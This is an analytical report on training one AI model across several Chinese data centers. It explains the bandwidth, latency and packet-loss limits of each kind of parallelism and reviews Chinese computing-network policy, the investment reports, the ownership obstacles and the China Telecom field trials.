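# Training one AI model across several Chinese data centers

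## How one training run is divided between data centers

Cross-site training means training a single AI model on chips in two or more data centers that exchange data during the run. In job scheduling, by contrast, a central system sends each whole job to whichever data center has room, which can fill idle machines but limits each run to what the biggest site can support. Cross-site training removes that limit but requires moving a great deal of data over long-distance fiber at every step.

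Chinese engineers have taken an interest in the idea because of where the country's AI hardware is and who made it. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on pooling data centers for training, describes the hardware as 少、杂、散, or few, mixed and scattered. Advanced accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's) are few because of foreign export restrictions, and rival operators divide up those that do arrive. The stock is mixed because Chinese chip makers pursue several designs at once and keep releasing new chips as they try to catch up with Nvidia. It is scattered because many local governments treat AI computing as public infrastructure, so local building projects spread the chips across different cities and regions.

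Pooling chips from several data centers is a fallback, even for people who build systems for it. 周 and colleagues concede that a company training a large general-purpose model would rather have all its chips in one building, or failing that, in two or three sites in the same city with the same owner and the same make of chip. They designed their own system for smaller work, such as a firm adapting an open model on a few dozen rented chips. How useful pooling is depends on how much it slows training.

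### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the parameters in steps, each using a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the layers in order. Each layer passes intermediate values, called activations, to the next, and the last layer predicts the following token. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much and in which direction a small change in that parameter would change the prediction error. Finally, an optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters.

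Thousands of chips work on each training step, and each needs the others' results before it can go on. *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models*, by Zhai, Cao and colleagues, describes how chips in Alibaba Cloud's clusters therefore alternate between computing and synchronizing. Ordinary cloud traffic is continuous and rarely fills more than a fifth of a network card's capacity, while training traffic comes in periodic bursts that reach 400 gigabits per second.

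Because the chips work in lock-step, the run can also go only as fast as its slowest part. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) points out that one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. It cites a ByteDance run in which chip after chip lost a little speed, until utilization (the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that a run achieves) had dropped from 40% to 30%. Outright failures waste more work. Zhai and colleagues found that customers typically save a copy of the run only every two to four hours, so a single fault in a 3,000-GPU job can waste about $30,000 of work. A fiber link between two cities adds another component that can slow or stop the whole run, since every chip at both ends depends on it.

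### What each kind of parallelism sends

Large runs combine several ways of dividing a training step among chips. Over a long link, the important differences are how much data each method sends and how often.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. At the end of the step the groups combine their gradients, so that every copy changes in the same way. When two sites divide the work like this, the chips within each site can first add up their gradients locally, and only one total per site has to cross the link:

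data-parallel traffic, each way, per step ≈ parameters × bytes per gradient

If a model has 100 billion parameters and each gradient takes 2 bytes, each site sends 200 gigabytes per step and receives the same amount. Over a link that carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction (a byte is eight bits), the exchange takes 8 seconds. This time does not depend on the number of tokens in the batch. The sites can also differ in size. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a campus with 75,000 GPUs takes a batch about three quarters the size of the one at a campus with 100,000, and the exchange computes a weighted average of the gradients.

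Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself. Each group of chips holds a consecutive block of layers, called a stage, and passes its activations to the next stage; in the backward pass gradients return the same way. If one site holds the first half of the layers and the other site the second half, the only traffic between them arises at the boundary. There, each token amounts to a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size:

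pipeline traffic, each way, per step ≈ tokens × hidden size × bytes per value

If the same model has a hidden size of 10,000 and a batch of 4 million tokens, then at 2 bytes per value, 80 gigabytes of activations go forward and 80 gigabytes of gradients come back. The link described earlier can carry both at once because they travel in opposite directions, so the transfer takes 3.2 seconds in total. A layout that crosses the boundary more than once multiplies this time. The transfer can also start before the end of the step, because a pipeline splits the batch into many microbatches and sends the data for each one as soon as it is ready. A microbatch of 8,000 tokens requires 160 megabytes in each direction.

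If both methods use the same number of bytes per value, a pipeline boundary sends less data than the gradient exchange below a certain number of tokens per step and more above it. That threshold is the number of parameters divided by the hidden size, here 10 million. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025), an ETH Zürich study of pipeline schedules for cross-site training, lists the two quantities for several real models. The last three columns below are calculated from its figures at 2 bytes per value.

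| Model | Parameters (billions) | Hidden size | Gradients per step, each way | Pipeline traffic per million tokens, each way | Tokens per step at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.24 | 4,096 | 14 GB | 8 GB | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.8 | 5,120 | 66 GB | 10 GB | 6.4 million |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 | 4,096 | 93 GB | 8 GB | 11.4 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 406 | 16,384 | 812 GB | 33 GB | 24.8 million |
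| DeepSeek V3 | 685 | 7,168 | 1,370 GB | 14 GB | 95.6 million |

DeepSeek V3 and Mixtral are mixture-of-experts models. They replace the one large block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and only a few of these process any given token. This adds parameters without widening the model, so it increases the gradient exchange but not the pipeline traffic. Chen and colleagues conclude that pipelines are generally the better choice between sites, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

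They support this with the ratio of gradient volume to pipeline volume, which is about 24 for Llama 3 405B and 182 for DeepSeek V3. These ratios usually overstate the difference, because they compare a whole step's gradients with the activations of one round of microbatches, and a step usually has many rounds. If a Llama step had 16 rounds, pipeline traffic would be only about a third smaller than gradient traffic.

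Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. No chip has a complete result for the layer until it has exchanged partial results with the others, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A model with 100 layers therefore needs 400 exchanges for every microbatch. If each exchange had to travel 2,000 kilometers, which takes light in optical fiber about 10 milliseconds, the delays alone would add up to 4 seconds per microbatch, regardless of bandwidth. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server or a group of chips with very fast connections.

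Expert parallelism, which places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, has the same problem, but worse. At each mixture-of-experts layer, tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. This moves a lot of data, and the traffic pattern changes with the text. Sequence parallelism, which splits one long text across several chips, also needs exchanges in every layer. Chen and colleagues rule out all three methods for links between data centers.

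That leaves data and pipeline parallelism, and practitioners differ on which to use. 周 and colleagues keep the gradient exchange inside each data center and send only pipeline traffic over the long-distance network. They add that a run with several parallel pipelines needs the bandwidth of one pipeline multiplied by the number of pipelines. Patel and colleagues, writing about American companies, mostly assume data parallelism.

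### Distance and bandwidth

Patel and colleagues put the speed of light in fiber at 208,188 kilometers per second, so light takes slightly under 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer. A 2,000-kilometer link therefore has a delay of about 10 milliseconds one way and 20 milliseconds round trip. No equipment can shorten this delay, and real routes take longer because cables do not run straight and the devices along them add delay.

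The time for one message is roughly this delay plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth, plus any time spent queuing behind other messages. The 160-megabyte microbatch from the example needs 6.4 milliseconds to get onto a 200-gigabit link and 10 milliseconds to travel, so distance accounts for most of its transfer time. The 200-gigabyte gradient exchange needs 8 seconds to get onto the link, so the few hundredths of a second added by distance are negligible. Whether training works over 2,000 kilometers therefore depends on the amount of data and the link's bandwidth as well as the distance.

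Bandwidth varies widely with the kind of connection. Chen and colleagues report that dedicated equipment between campuses up to 40 kilometers apart offers 200 gigabits per second per port, with delays of at most 200 microseconds. Between cloud regions, they report measured rates of 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second and delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds. At 5 gigabits per second, the gradient exchange in the example would take more than five minutes per step.

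Patel and colleagues nevertheless expect delay to be the main limit in the long run. They reason that most of the cost of a fiber route is in permits and trenches, so a builder who lays 200 fiber pairs can lay 1,000 for only slightly more. They imagine links of a petabit per second between regions, 5,000 times the bandwidth of the link in the example. They may well be right for someone able to build at that scale, but for existing sites that share existing fiber, bandwidth is the first thing to check.

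### Hiding the transfer behind computation

A transfer does not slow training if the chips have other work to do until it finishes. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a job that computes for 4 seconds per step and can start sending data halfway through. A communication delay of less than a second does not slow that job, but any delay lengthens the step in a job with 2-second steps.

To apply this to the example, we need the computing time per step. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token, with 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. For 100 billion parameters and 4 million tokens, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per step. With 1,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion FLOP per second, the step takes 6 seconds.

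The pipeline's 3.2 seconds of traffic fit inside those 6 seconds, in principle. At half the bandwidth, the traffic would take 6.4 seconds, and no schedule could hide it all. Even with enough bandwidth, delays recur throughout the step. In the usual schedule, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one microbatch and a backward pass for an earlier one, and it cannot begin a backward pass until the gradient has come back from the other site. Chen and colleagues show that the lost time grows in proportion to the number of microbatches. If the 1,000 chips form 20 parallel pipelines, each pipeline handles 25 microbatches per step, and a stall of one 20-millisecond round trip per microbatch adds half a second to the 6 seconds.

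Sending more microbatches ahead before the first gradients return ensures that there is always something to compute. In the system built by 周 and colleagues, each stage runs as many forward passes as it can at the start and begins to receive the next microbatch before it computes on the current one. The system also copies outgoing data from the accelerator's memory to the server's main memory and has the CPU handle the transfer, because computation and communication would otherwise compete for the accelerator. Sending microbatches ahead takes more memory, because a stage must keep the activations of every microbatch whose gradient has not yet come back. Chen and colleagues use software to reorder the work to suit the link's delay and bandwidth. They report up to 33.6% less training time than conventional schedules with the same memory. With more memory, their schedules come close to the speed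 of a pipeline with no delay.

With data parallelism, the exchange between sites is harder to overlap with computation. A site that splits its batch into microbatches adds up their gradients as it goes, so the total for a layer is complete only after the last microbatch. In the example, only a small fraction of a second of computation then remains to overlap with an 8-second exchange. Starting the next step on some layers while others are still in transit helps a little, but most of the exchange still adds to the computing time, so the site computes for 6 seconds and waits for about 8.

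Larger batches make a cross-site run more efficient because the gradient exchange does not grow with the batch. Relative efficiency is the throughput of a cross-site run divided by the throughput of the same chips in one site. In the example, a step of 4 million tokens takes 6 seconds of computation and 8 seconds of exchange. If none of the exchange overlaps with computation, relative efficiency is 6 ÷ 14, or 43%. With 16 million tokens per step, computation takes 24 seconds and the exchange still takes 8, so relative efficiency rises to 75%.

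Larger batches help pipelines by reducing the share of time their stages sit idle. They don't change the bandwidth a pipeline needs, because its traffic grows along with the batch. At the start of each step, later stages wait for their first input, and at the end, stages run out of work. The idle share is about (stages − 1) ÷ (microbatches + stages − 1), so ten stages are idle 26% of the time with 25 microbatches and 8% with 100. A long link also adds a delay once at the start and once at the end of each step, and a larger batch spreads these delays over more work.

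Beyond a certain batch size, the model learns less from each additional token, so a run may process more tokens per second without the model learning any faster.

### Lost packets

All of this assumes that the link delivers all the data sent over it. Training clusters mostly communicate by RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which one machine writes directly into another's memory without using the receiving machine's processor. RDMA is very fast, but many network cards recover from errors with a crude method called go-back-N. When a packet is lost, the receiving card discards the packets that follow it, and the sending card resends everything from the lost packet onward.

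One lost packet can force the sender to repeat all the data in transit. This is tolerable inside a data center, where a 200-gigabit connection with a round trip of 10 microseconds has only about 250 kilobytes in transit at any moment. Over 2,000 kilometers, the same connection has 500 megabytes in transit, or about 120,000 packets of 4 kilobytes. At a loss rate of one packet in 100,000, which is low for a wide-area network, more than one packet is lost per round trip on average, and the link spends over half its time resending data.

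Better cards could keep the packets that arrive after a gap and request only the missing one, but they would need memory to store them. *NetRT Enhancing RDMA with Retransmission Offloading in Data Center Networks* (2025) describes a widely used Nvidia card with 2 megabytes of memory, and cites a 25% fall in throughput from a loss rate of 0.1%. Data center operators prevent loss instead, by having a switch send a signal to pause when its buffer is filling up. Over 2,000 kilometers, that signal takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, and the switch would need room for up to half a gigabyte of data in the meantime.

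Packet loss can be handled in several ways. *SDR-RDMA* (2025), which includes measurements of packet loss between the Swiss cities of Lugano and Lausanne, argues that no single recovery method is ideal and moves the choice into software. 周 and colleagues place a gateway at each site that confirms packets locally, keeps copies and resends only the missing ones. The gateways must also keep packets in order, because a standard network card treats a packet arriving out of order as a sign of loss. This prevents one connection from being spread freely over several routes. They also run the traffic over a deterministic network, which reserves capacity and limits the delay and its variation for chosen traffic, so their results do not carry over to an ordinary shared line.

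### Relative efficiency, utilization and the size of a run

Relative efficiency is the figure that most reports of cross-site training give, and it is easy to misread. It measures what distance costs. It does not measure how well the chips are working, which is what utilization is for. The two are connected in a simple way:

utilization across sites = utilization in one site × relative efficiency

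A slow baseline can therefore make relative efficiency look better, because a given transfer takes up a smaller share of each step when the chips are slower. In the example with 4 million tokens per step, if poor software cut the sustained speed of each of the 1,000 chips from 400 trillion to 100 trillion FLOP per second, computation would take 24 seconds per step and the gradient exchange would still take 8. Relative efficiency would rise from 43% to 75%, but each step would take 32 seconds instead of 14, so the run would be less than half as fast.

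Batch size can affect the ratio in a similar way. In the 2,000-kilometer test by Purple Mountain Laboratories, the institute behind the white paper, Zhou and colleagues reached 97.95% of single-site throughput with a larger batch, which had also raised the single-site baseline from 337 to 415 tokens per GPU per second. A ratio near 100% shows that the link slowed training very little, but it doesn't show how much training got done unless the baseline's utilization is also known.

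For that, the useful quantity is the total number of operations:

run size in FLOP = chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × time

Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the same chips were split between two sites and ran at a relative efficiency of 75%, utilization would fall to 30% and the total to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

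Chinese sites hold many makes of chip, so comparing them requires a common unit. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it estimates data-center capacity, defines a site's H100-equivalent as the number of H100s that would match its peak 8-bit performance. This is the number of chips multiplied by the peak rate of each, divided by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The group uses 8-bit rates without "sparsity", a feature that doubles the advertised figure by skipping zeros, because to its knowledge most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers and do not use sparsity.

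An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. Memory, connections between chips and the maturity of the software all affect how much of that peak a run achieves, and two sites with the same rating can differ widely in all of them. Utilization also depends on which number format's peak it is measured against. A run that reaches 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak reaches only 20% of its 8-bit peak, so multiplying H100-equivalents based on the 8-bit peak by a utilization figure based on the 16-bit peak overstates the run's computation by a factor of two.

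## East Data West Computing and the national computing network

The Chinese government runs two linked programs for the country's data centers. East Data West Computing (东数西算), which began in 2022, steers new data centers toward a few chosen regions and moves work from the crowded coast to the interior. The national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网) is meant to connect these data centers, so that a customer anywhere in the country can buy computing from any of them.

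The computing network mostly finds a data center with free machines and sends the customer's job there. Officials and engineers like to compare it to the power grid. In 新华网's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, says that using computing should be as convenient as using electricity. The comparison is a little misleading because a grid combines the output of many power stations and can deliver it all to one large factory.

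### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In May 2021, the central government published a plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, that chose the program's eight hub regions. Four have many users and strong demand: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu–Chongqing, and the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate.

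Large data centers within a hub are grouped into clusters. To avoid a rush of uncoordinated building, planners at first allowed at most two clusters in each of the four populous hubs and one in each of the others, for a maximum of twelve. According to China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022), the authorities had approved ten by the beginning of March 2022.

Cheap electricity is probably the strongest reason to build data centers in the west. A manager at China Mobile's cloud center in Inner Mongolia, cited by Global Times, puts the price there at about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze delta. At those prices, a data center that draws a constant 100 megawatts would save about 400 million yuan a year by moving to Inner Mongolia. The cool air also reduces the energy needed for cooling, and builders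 in the interior do not have to compete with large cities for land and water. By May 2026, Inner Mongolia had about one seventh of the country's computing power.

Distance limits what kind of work can move west. The 2021 scheme gave the western clusters background processing, offline analysis and backup storage, none of which needs a quick reply. It listed AI inference (running a finished model to answer users) among the services that do need one, and did not mention model training.

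### The links between hubs

The 2021 scheme also set the first latency targets. Data should travel between a cluster and its users in no more than about 20 milliseconds one way, and between a city data center and its users in no more than 10. By the end of 2022 the one-way delay between hubs was already below 20 milliseconds, according to *中国综合算力评价白皮书(2023 年)* (2023), a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In October 2023 the government issued *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划* (2023), an action plan for computing infrastructure that tightened the targets to 1 millisecond at the city level and 5 at the hub level, with direct one-hop links between clusters.

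*全国一体化算力网加快建设* (刘, 2026) reports on a June 2026 briefing by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. The NDRC's spokeswoman said that by the end of 2025, 145 trunk cables connected the eight hubs and every province could reach them in under 20 milliseconds.

A delay of 20 milliseconds corresponds to a little over 4,000 kilometers of fiber. Data and pipeline parallelism can both tolerate that delay. Bandwidth and packet loss are harder problems, and the hub targets do not cover them. The industry ministry reports more than 70 large links around the hubs in two years and a 10% improvement in "network performance", but does not give the links' capacity or explain what it measured. 央视财经's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！“算”出我国数字经济新底座* (2026) reports that new cables along the high-speed railways carry 16 times as much as the previous generation. Many customers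 share a trunk cable, however, so this figure does not show how much capacity one training run could reserve, or at what price.

### From the 2023 opinions to the 15th Five-Year Plan

In December 2023 five government bodies, including the NDRC and the National Data Administration, issued "implementation opinions" on building the national network. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023), the target was a first version of a comprehensive system by the end of 2025, with more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity in the hubs. The authorities also asked for ways to connect computing resources that have different owners, use different kinds of chips and are in different places.

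Read with the rest of the opinions, that request fits a pool of machines shared by many customers, each using a few at a time. Taken alone, it could also describe cross-site training, as could the "pool" of hubs in South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. 罗, 张 and colleagues (2025), in a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, quote two of the opinions' requests: to deploy technology for orchestrating and dispatching computing and network capacity together, and to explore ways of operating them jointly.

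The National Data Administration explained the opinions in an interview, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运*, which 鄂温克族自治旗人民政府办公室 (2024) republished for a county in Inner Mongolia. The agency defines the network as infrastructure for dispatching and operating much of the country's computing resources as one system. City, provincial and regional dispatch platforms connect to a national one, and western hubs pair with eastern and central cities to take on those cities' computing work.

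The same interview lists model training among the work that can move west because it tolerates high latency. Training does tolerate delay between the customer and the data center. Someone in Shanghai who trains a model in Gansu loses nothing if each command takes 20 milliseconds to arrive. The interview does not discuss the delay between chips working on the same run, which is a separate issue. Moving training west, in this sense, means sending the whole run to one place.

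The industry ministry's more detailed interconnection action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, followed in 2025. By 2026 the ministry wanted standards, identifiers and rules in place, along with national, regional and industry platforms that can match computing supply with demand across owners, chip architectures and regions. By 2028 it wants most of the country's public computing to connect in standard ways, so that customers can find capacity in real time and use it on demand. Neither goal covers the size of a single job.

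A more technical scheme for the platforms, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes what a regional or industry node should contain. Its service center registers computing resources, handles trades, dispatches tasks and distributes data. Another system helps customers compare resources, and a third monitors how the resources run, so the node would work as a marketplace for computing.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, made the network a higher political priority but did not settle its design. 人民日报's *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026) quotes the plan's call for further work on East Data West Computing, a multi-tier computing system and a national integrated network. The government then made the network one of "six networks" for priority investment, alongside water, power, communications, urban pipelines and logistics. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reports that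 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for the network in October 2026. The national informatization plan, summarized in 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026), repeated the call to speed up construction.

### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

Since June 2026, many reports have mentioned a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers with at least 80% domestic technology. The original source is Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), published on June 9, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a blueprint under which state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers and connect them by 2028. Government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money. They also said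 that discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the sum to January 2025, when officials presenting guidelines for data infrastructure projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. That projection may well be the source of the number, but it does not account for the 80% share or the 2028 date, for which Bloomberg's sources remain the only evidence.

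There is no public sign that the government has adopted the plan as Bloomberg described it. At a briefing on July 31, the NDRC cited a figure twice as large. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) reports that the commission's spokesman said "relevant institutions" expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network by 2030. This was an outside estimate, not a budget. The commission was still drawing up specific plans for each of the six networks. The October guidelines made the network official policy, which is different from approving a particular sum or quota.

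An 80% quota would also be hard to meet. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that SMIC, the foundry that Chinese AI chip designers depend on, was running its most advanced stable process at over 93% of capacity, and that high-bandwidth memory was scarce. It cites an estimate that domestic suppliers will meet about 76% of Chinese demand for AI chips by 2030. The state network could still reach 80% if it got first pick of the domestic chips, but this would leave fewer for other buyers, because a quota changes who makes the chips without increasing their number.

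### What the capacity figures leave out

At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" (智能算力), the official term for AI computing power, up 177% in a year. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. English reports often omit the precision of these operations, but *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives it as FP16, or 16-bit numbers. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s. The true number is lower if some operators reported their chips' rates with sparsity, and would be 1.1 million if all of them did.

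A second figure from the same briefing, 71.4%, is the rack occupancy rate (上架率), or how much of the available rack space holds equipment. Global Times translates the term as the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities, but a data center's racks can be full while its chips are idle. The figure also covers computing facilities of all kinds, including those without AI accelerators, so it doesn't show how much AI capacity is free.

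Neither figure shows which companies made the chips, how old they are or who controls them. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (古 and 杨, 2026) adds that 52 facilities have more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, but does not break these facilities down by size.

The share of capacity that serves inference is also missing, and it may be large. Chinese AI services processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. If an average model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, that requires almost 100 EFLOPS of sustained computation. Chips running inference often achieve only a small part of their peak rate. At 10% to 20% utilization, the work would occupy 500 to 1,000 EFLOPS, or roughly a quarter to a half of March capacity. These assumptions are guesses, and services that reuse stored results for repeated text need less computation. Still, the computing power available for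 training is probably far below 2,185 EFLOPS.

### Job scheduling or cross-site training?

The documents mainly provide for job scheduling. They also support research that could help cross-site training, but they set no target for a training run across hubs.

The part of the network already in operation also works this way. The national supercomputing internet, with its core node in Zhengzhou, connects more than 30 computing centers with 200,000 GPU cards. According to 央视财经, a customer states what a job needs, and the platform finds suitable machines, queues the job and shifts work away from busy periods. Sugon, the company behind the node, says this scheduling raised use across the network from under 50% to full load. The figure is the company's own and "full load" is vague, but good scheduling can fill many idle machines.

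The national computing network cannot make any single job larger than one center can run. The Zhengzhou node has a little over 60,000 accelerators. If that is the largest of the 30 centers, no ordinary job on the network can use more than about 60,000, even when all 200,000 are free.

Dispatch on a national scale is still unfinished. The national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected about 70% of the country's intelligent computing by July 2026, according to 新华网. A month earlier, the NDRC's spokeswoman acknowledged that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and dispatch still needed a breakthrough, 刘 reports.

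The industry ministry's action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, contains some evidence on the other side. In a box near the end, the ministry calls for "mixed training" of models with a trillion to ten trillion parameters on clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 cards of different makes. It also calls for dispatch systems that can schedule tasks on 10,000 cards. Neither passage mentions spreading a job over several sites, and one campus with several makes of chip would satisfy both. Elsewhere in the plan, the ministry asks for research into long-distance networks that lose no packets. A cross-site run would need such a network, but so would a customer who wants to send a large dataset to Gansu quickly.

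In 环球网's *“1ms城市算网”能做什么?*, Guo Liang, an engineer at CAICT, says that direct links between data centers in the same city would let them compute jointly with a delay of 1 millisecond, and he names model training as a use. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in that time, which is enough to cross a metropolitan area but far less than the distance from Shanghai to Gansu.

The most prominent advocate of linking distant data centers is Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories. In October 2026 he argued in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, for a "high-speed rail for computing power" and cited the 2,000-kilometer test that had reportedly reached 98% of single-site efficiency. As Ginger River Review notes, publishing in *Qiushi* gives the proposal political weight. But Liu's own laboratory developed the technology he recommends, and the article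 does not commit any ministry to use it.

Officials usually plan larger sites to support larger training runs. In June 2026 Chongqing published *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2026), a plan to connect the dispatch platform for western China to others around the country and to build a cluster of at least 10,000 cards with partners in Xinjiang. The plan does not propose joining smaller clusters to reach that size. In November three national agencies issued a roadmap to 2030 that also calls for clusters of more than 10,000 cards, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). The roadmap's faster links run between computing hubs and areas of high demand, where they are needed to serve customers.

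### Divided ownership

Even with a fast link between two data centers, using both at once requires the agreement of their owners, who may be a telecom operator and a city government with separate customers and contracts. Job scheduling can work around this fairly easily, because each job needs only one owner's consent and machines. But cross-site training requires the owners to run their data centers as one for weeks or months.

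Each center's software decides which job runs next, but a cross-site run needs chips at both centers for the same period. Suppose that each of two centers has enough free chips for its half of the run 30% of the time. If these times are independent, both have enough only 9% of the time. One center can hold its chips idle until the other is ready, but then someone has to pay for them. A joint reservation system would solve this. The ministry's action plan does not include one, but it calls for common procedures for connecting, dispatching, running and withdrawing resources, which a reservation system could build on.

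An owner's other priorities can disrupt a run after it has started. Under ordinary scheduling, an owner who takes back a few hundred chips for an important local customer interrupts only one job. In a cross-site run, this also stops the chips at the other center, and both centers have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Planned maintenance has the same effect unless both owners agree on the dates.

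Machines in different centers also need a way to address each other. Data centers commonly use the same ranges of private network addresses, much as two office buildings can both have a room 101. This isn't a problem when a job runs in one center and the customer only needs to reach that center's public address. If machines in two centers have to exchange data directly, one owner must renumber its machines or a gateway must translate the addresses. The action plan's "computing identifiers" have a different purpose, which is to help platforms list computing resources and customers find them. They record each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specifications.

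Billing for a cross-site run is awkward because the centers affect each other's output. The ministry encourages operators to sell capacity by the card-hour, meaning one accelerator for one hour, which works well for a job in one place. A cross-site run at 75% relative efficiency uses four card-hours to do work that would take three at a single site. The customer, the two data centers and the company that owns the fiber have to decide who pays for the fourth. If one center has slower chips, the faster center may spend part of every step waiting, and its owner will still want full payment. The network also needs rules for who is responsible when a fault at one center, or on the connection between them, wastes several hours at both.

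Some of these problems disappear when one company owns both the data centers and the fiber between them. If China Mobile and China Telecom run most of the new data centers, as Bloomberg's sources expect, each could connect its own sites with a single queue, address plan and set of priorities. Combining the two companies' sites would still require an agreement between them, and nobody has explained how the network would include the data centers of private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

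## Telecom operators' field trials

China Telecom owns both AI data centers and the fiber between them, so it can test cross-site training without negotiating with another company. *算力城域网白皮书* (朱, 胡 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by China Telecom, Huawei and others, lists the operator's main sites as two public training centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, three centers in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and seven regional ones. Most Chinese AI data centers are much smaller, with more than 70% at 100 to 300 PFLOPS each, according to the white paper (one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second). If those are 16-bit figures, a typical center has the computing power of only 100 to 300 H100s.

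The operator's two best-documented trials used 1,024 GPUs each and reportedly ran nearly as fast as training at a single site. Both reports are announcements of a few paragraphs that omit most of what an engineer would need to check the result.

### 175 billion parameters over 120 kilometers

In the shorter trial, China Telecom linked two data centers, Wuqing and Runze, and trained a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* gives a relative efficiency of over 95% for both pipeline parallelism and data parallelism. This suggests that the engineers tried two layouts, one sending pipeline traffic between the data centers and the other sending data-parallel traffic, but the company does not describe either.

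The 120 kilometers is the length of fiber the signal traveled by looping several times between sites that can be much closer together. Looping is a fair test of delay, since light takes about 0.6 milliseconds to cover that distance in fiber, but a weaker test of reliability. A signal that passes repeatedly through the same cable is exposed to fewer different pieces of equipment, road works and maintenance crews than one that crosses 120 kilometers of countryside.

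China Telecom did not disclose the make of chip, the number of chips at each site, the link's total capacity, the batch size or the duration of the trial. The word "GPU" doesn't identify the make, because people often use it for any accelerator. The company also gave no single-site speed, which matters because a slow baseline can raise relative efficiency without making the run any faster.

The trial probably ran only enough training steps to measure speed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which takes roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That would take 1,024 chips nine days at a sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second each, or more than three weeks at 150 trillion. China Telecom would presumably have mentioned the finished model if it had completed such a run, but it mentions neither a finished model nor a token count. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so by the time of the trial it was mainly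 useful as a standard model size for speed tests.

According to the announcement, the failure of a single 800-gigabit wavelength could reduce computing efficiency by over 40%. If a link has *n* equal wavelengths and loses one, a training run should lose at most 1/*n* of its speed, even if it spends all its time communicating. A loss of over 40% therefore means either that the link had only one or two wavelengths, or that the failure did more than remove bandwidth, perhaps by congesting the remaining wavelengths until they dropped packets.

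Interruptions longer than 100 milliseconds could seriously slow the run or stop it, so China Telecom used automatic rerouting that restored the connection within 50 milliseconds, which is fast for an optical network. *Joint Release of World's First C+L Band Integrated 80×800G WDM Trial Results* (2025), an Optical Connections feature sponsored by the equipment maker ZTE, describes another China Telecom trial in which rerouting took about 30 seconds. An ordinary backup route of that kind would be far too slow to keep a training run going.

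A later journal article, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), may describe the same installation. It reports a performance loss of 3% with 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 kilometers apart. Lei, Xu and colleagues work for China Telecom and Huawei, and the distance and number of GPUs match, but the two could still be separate trials.

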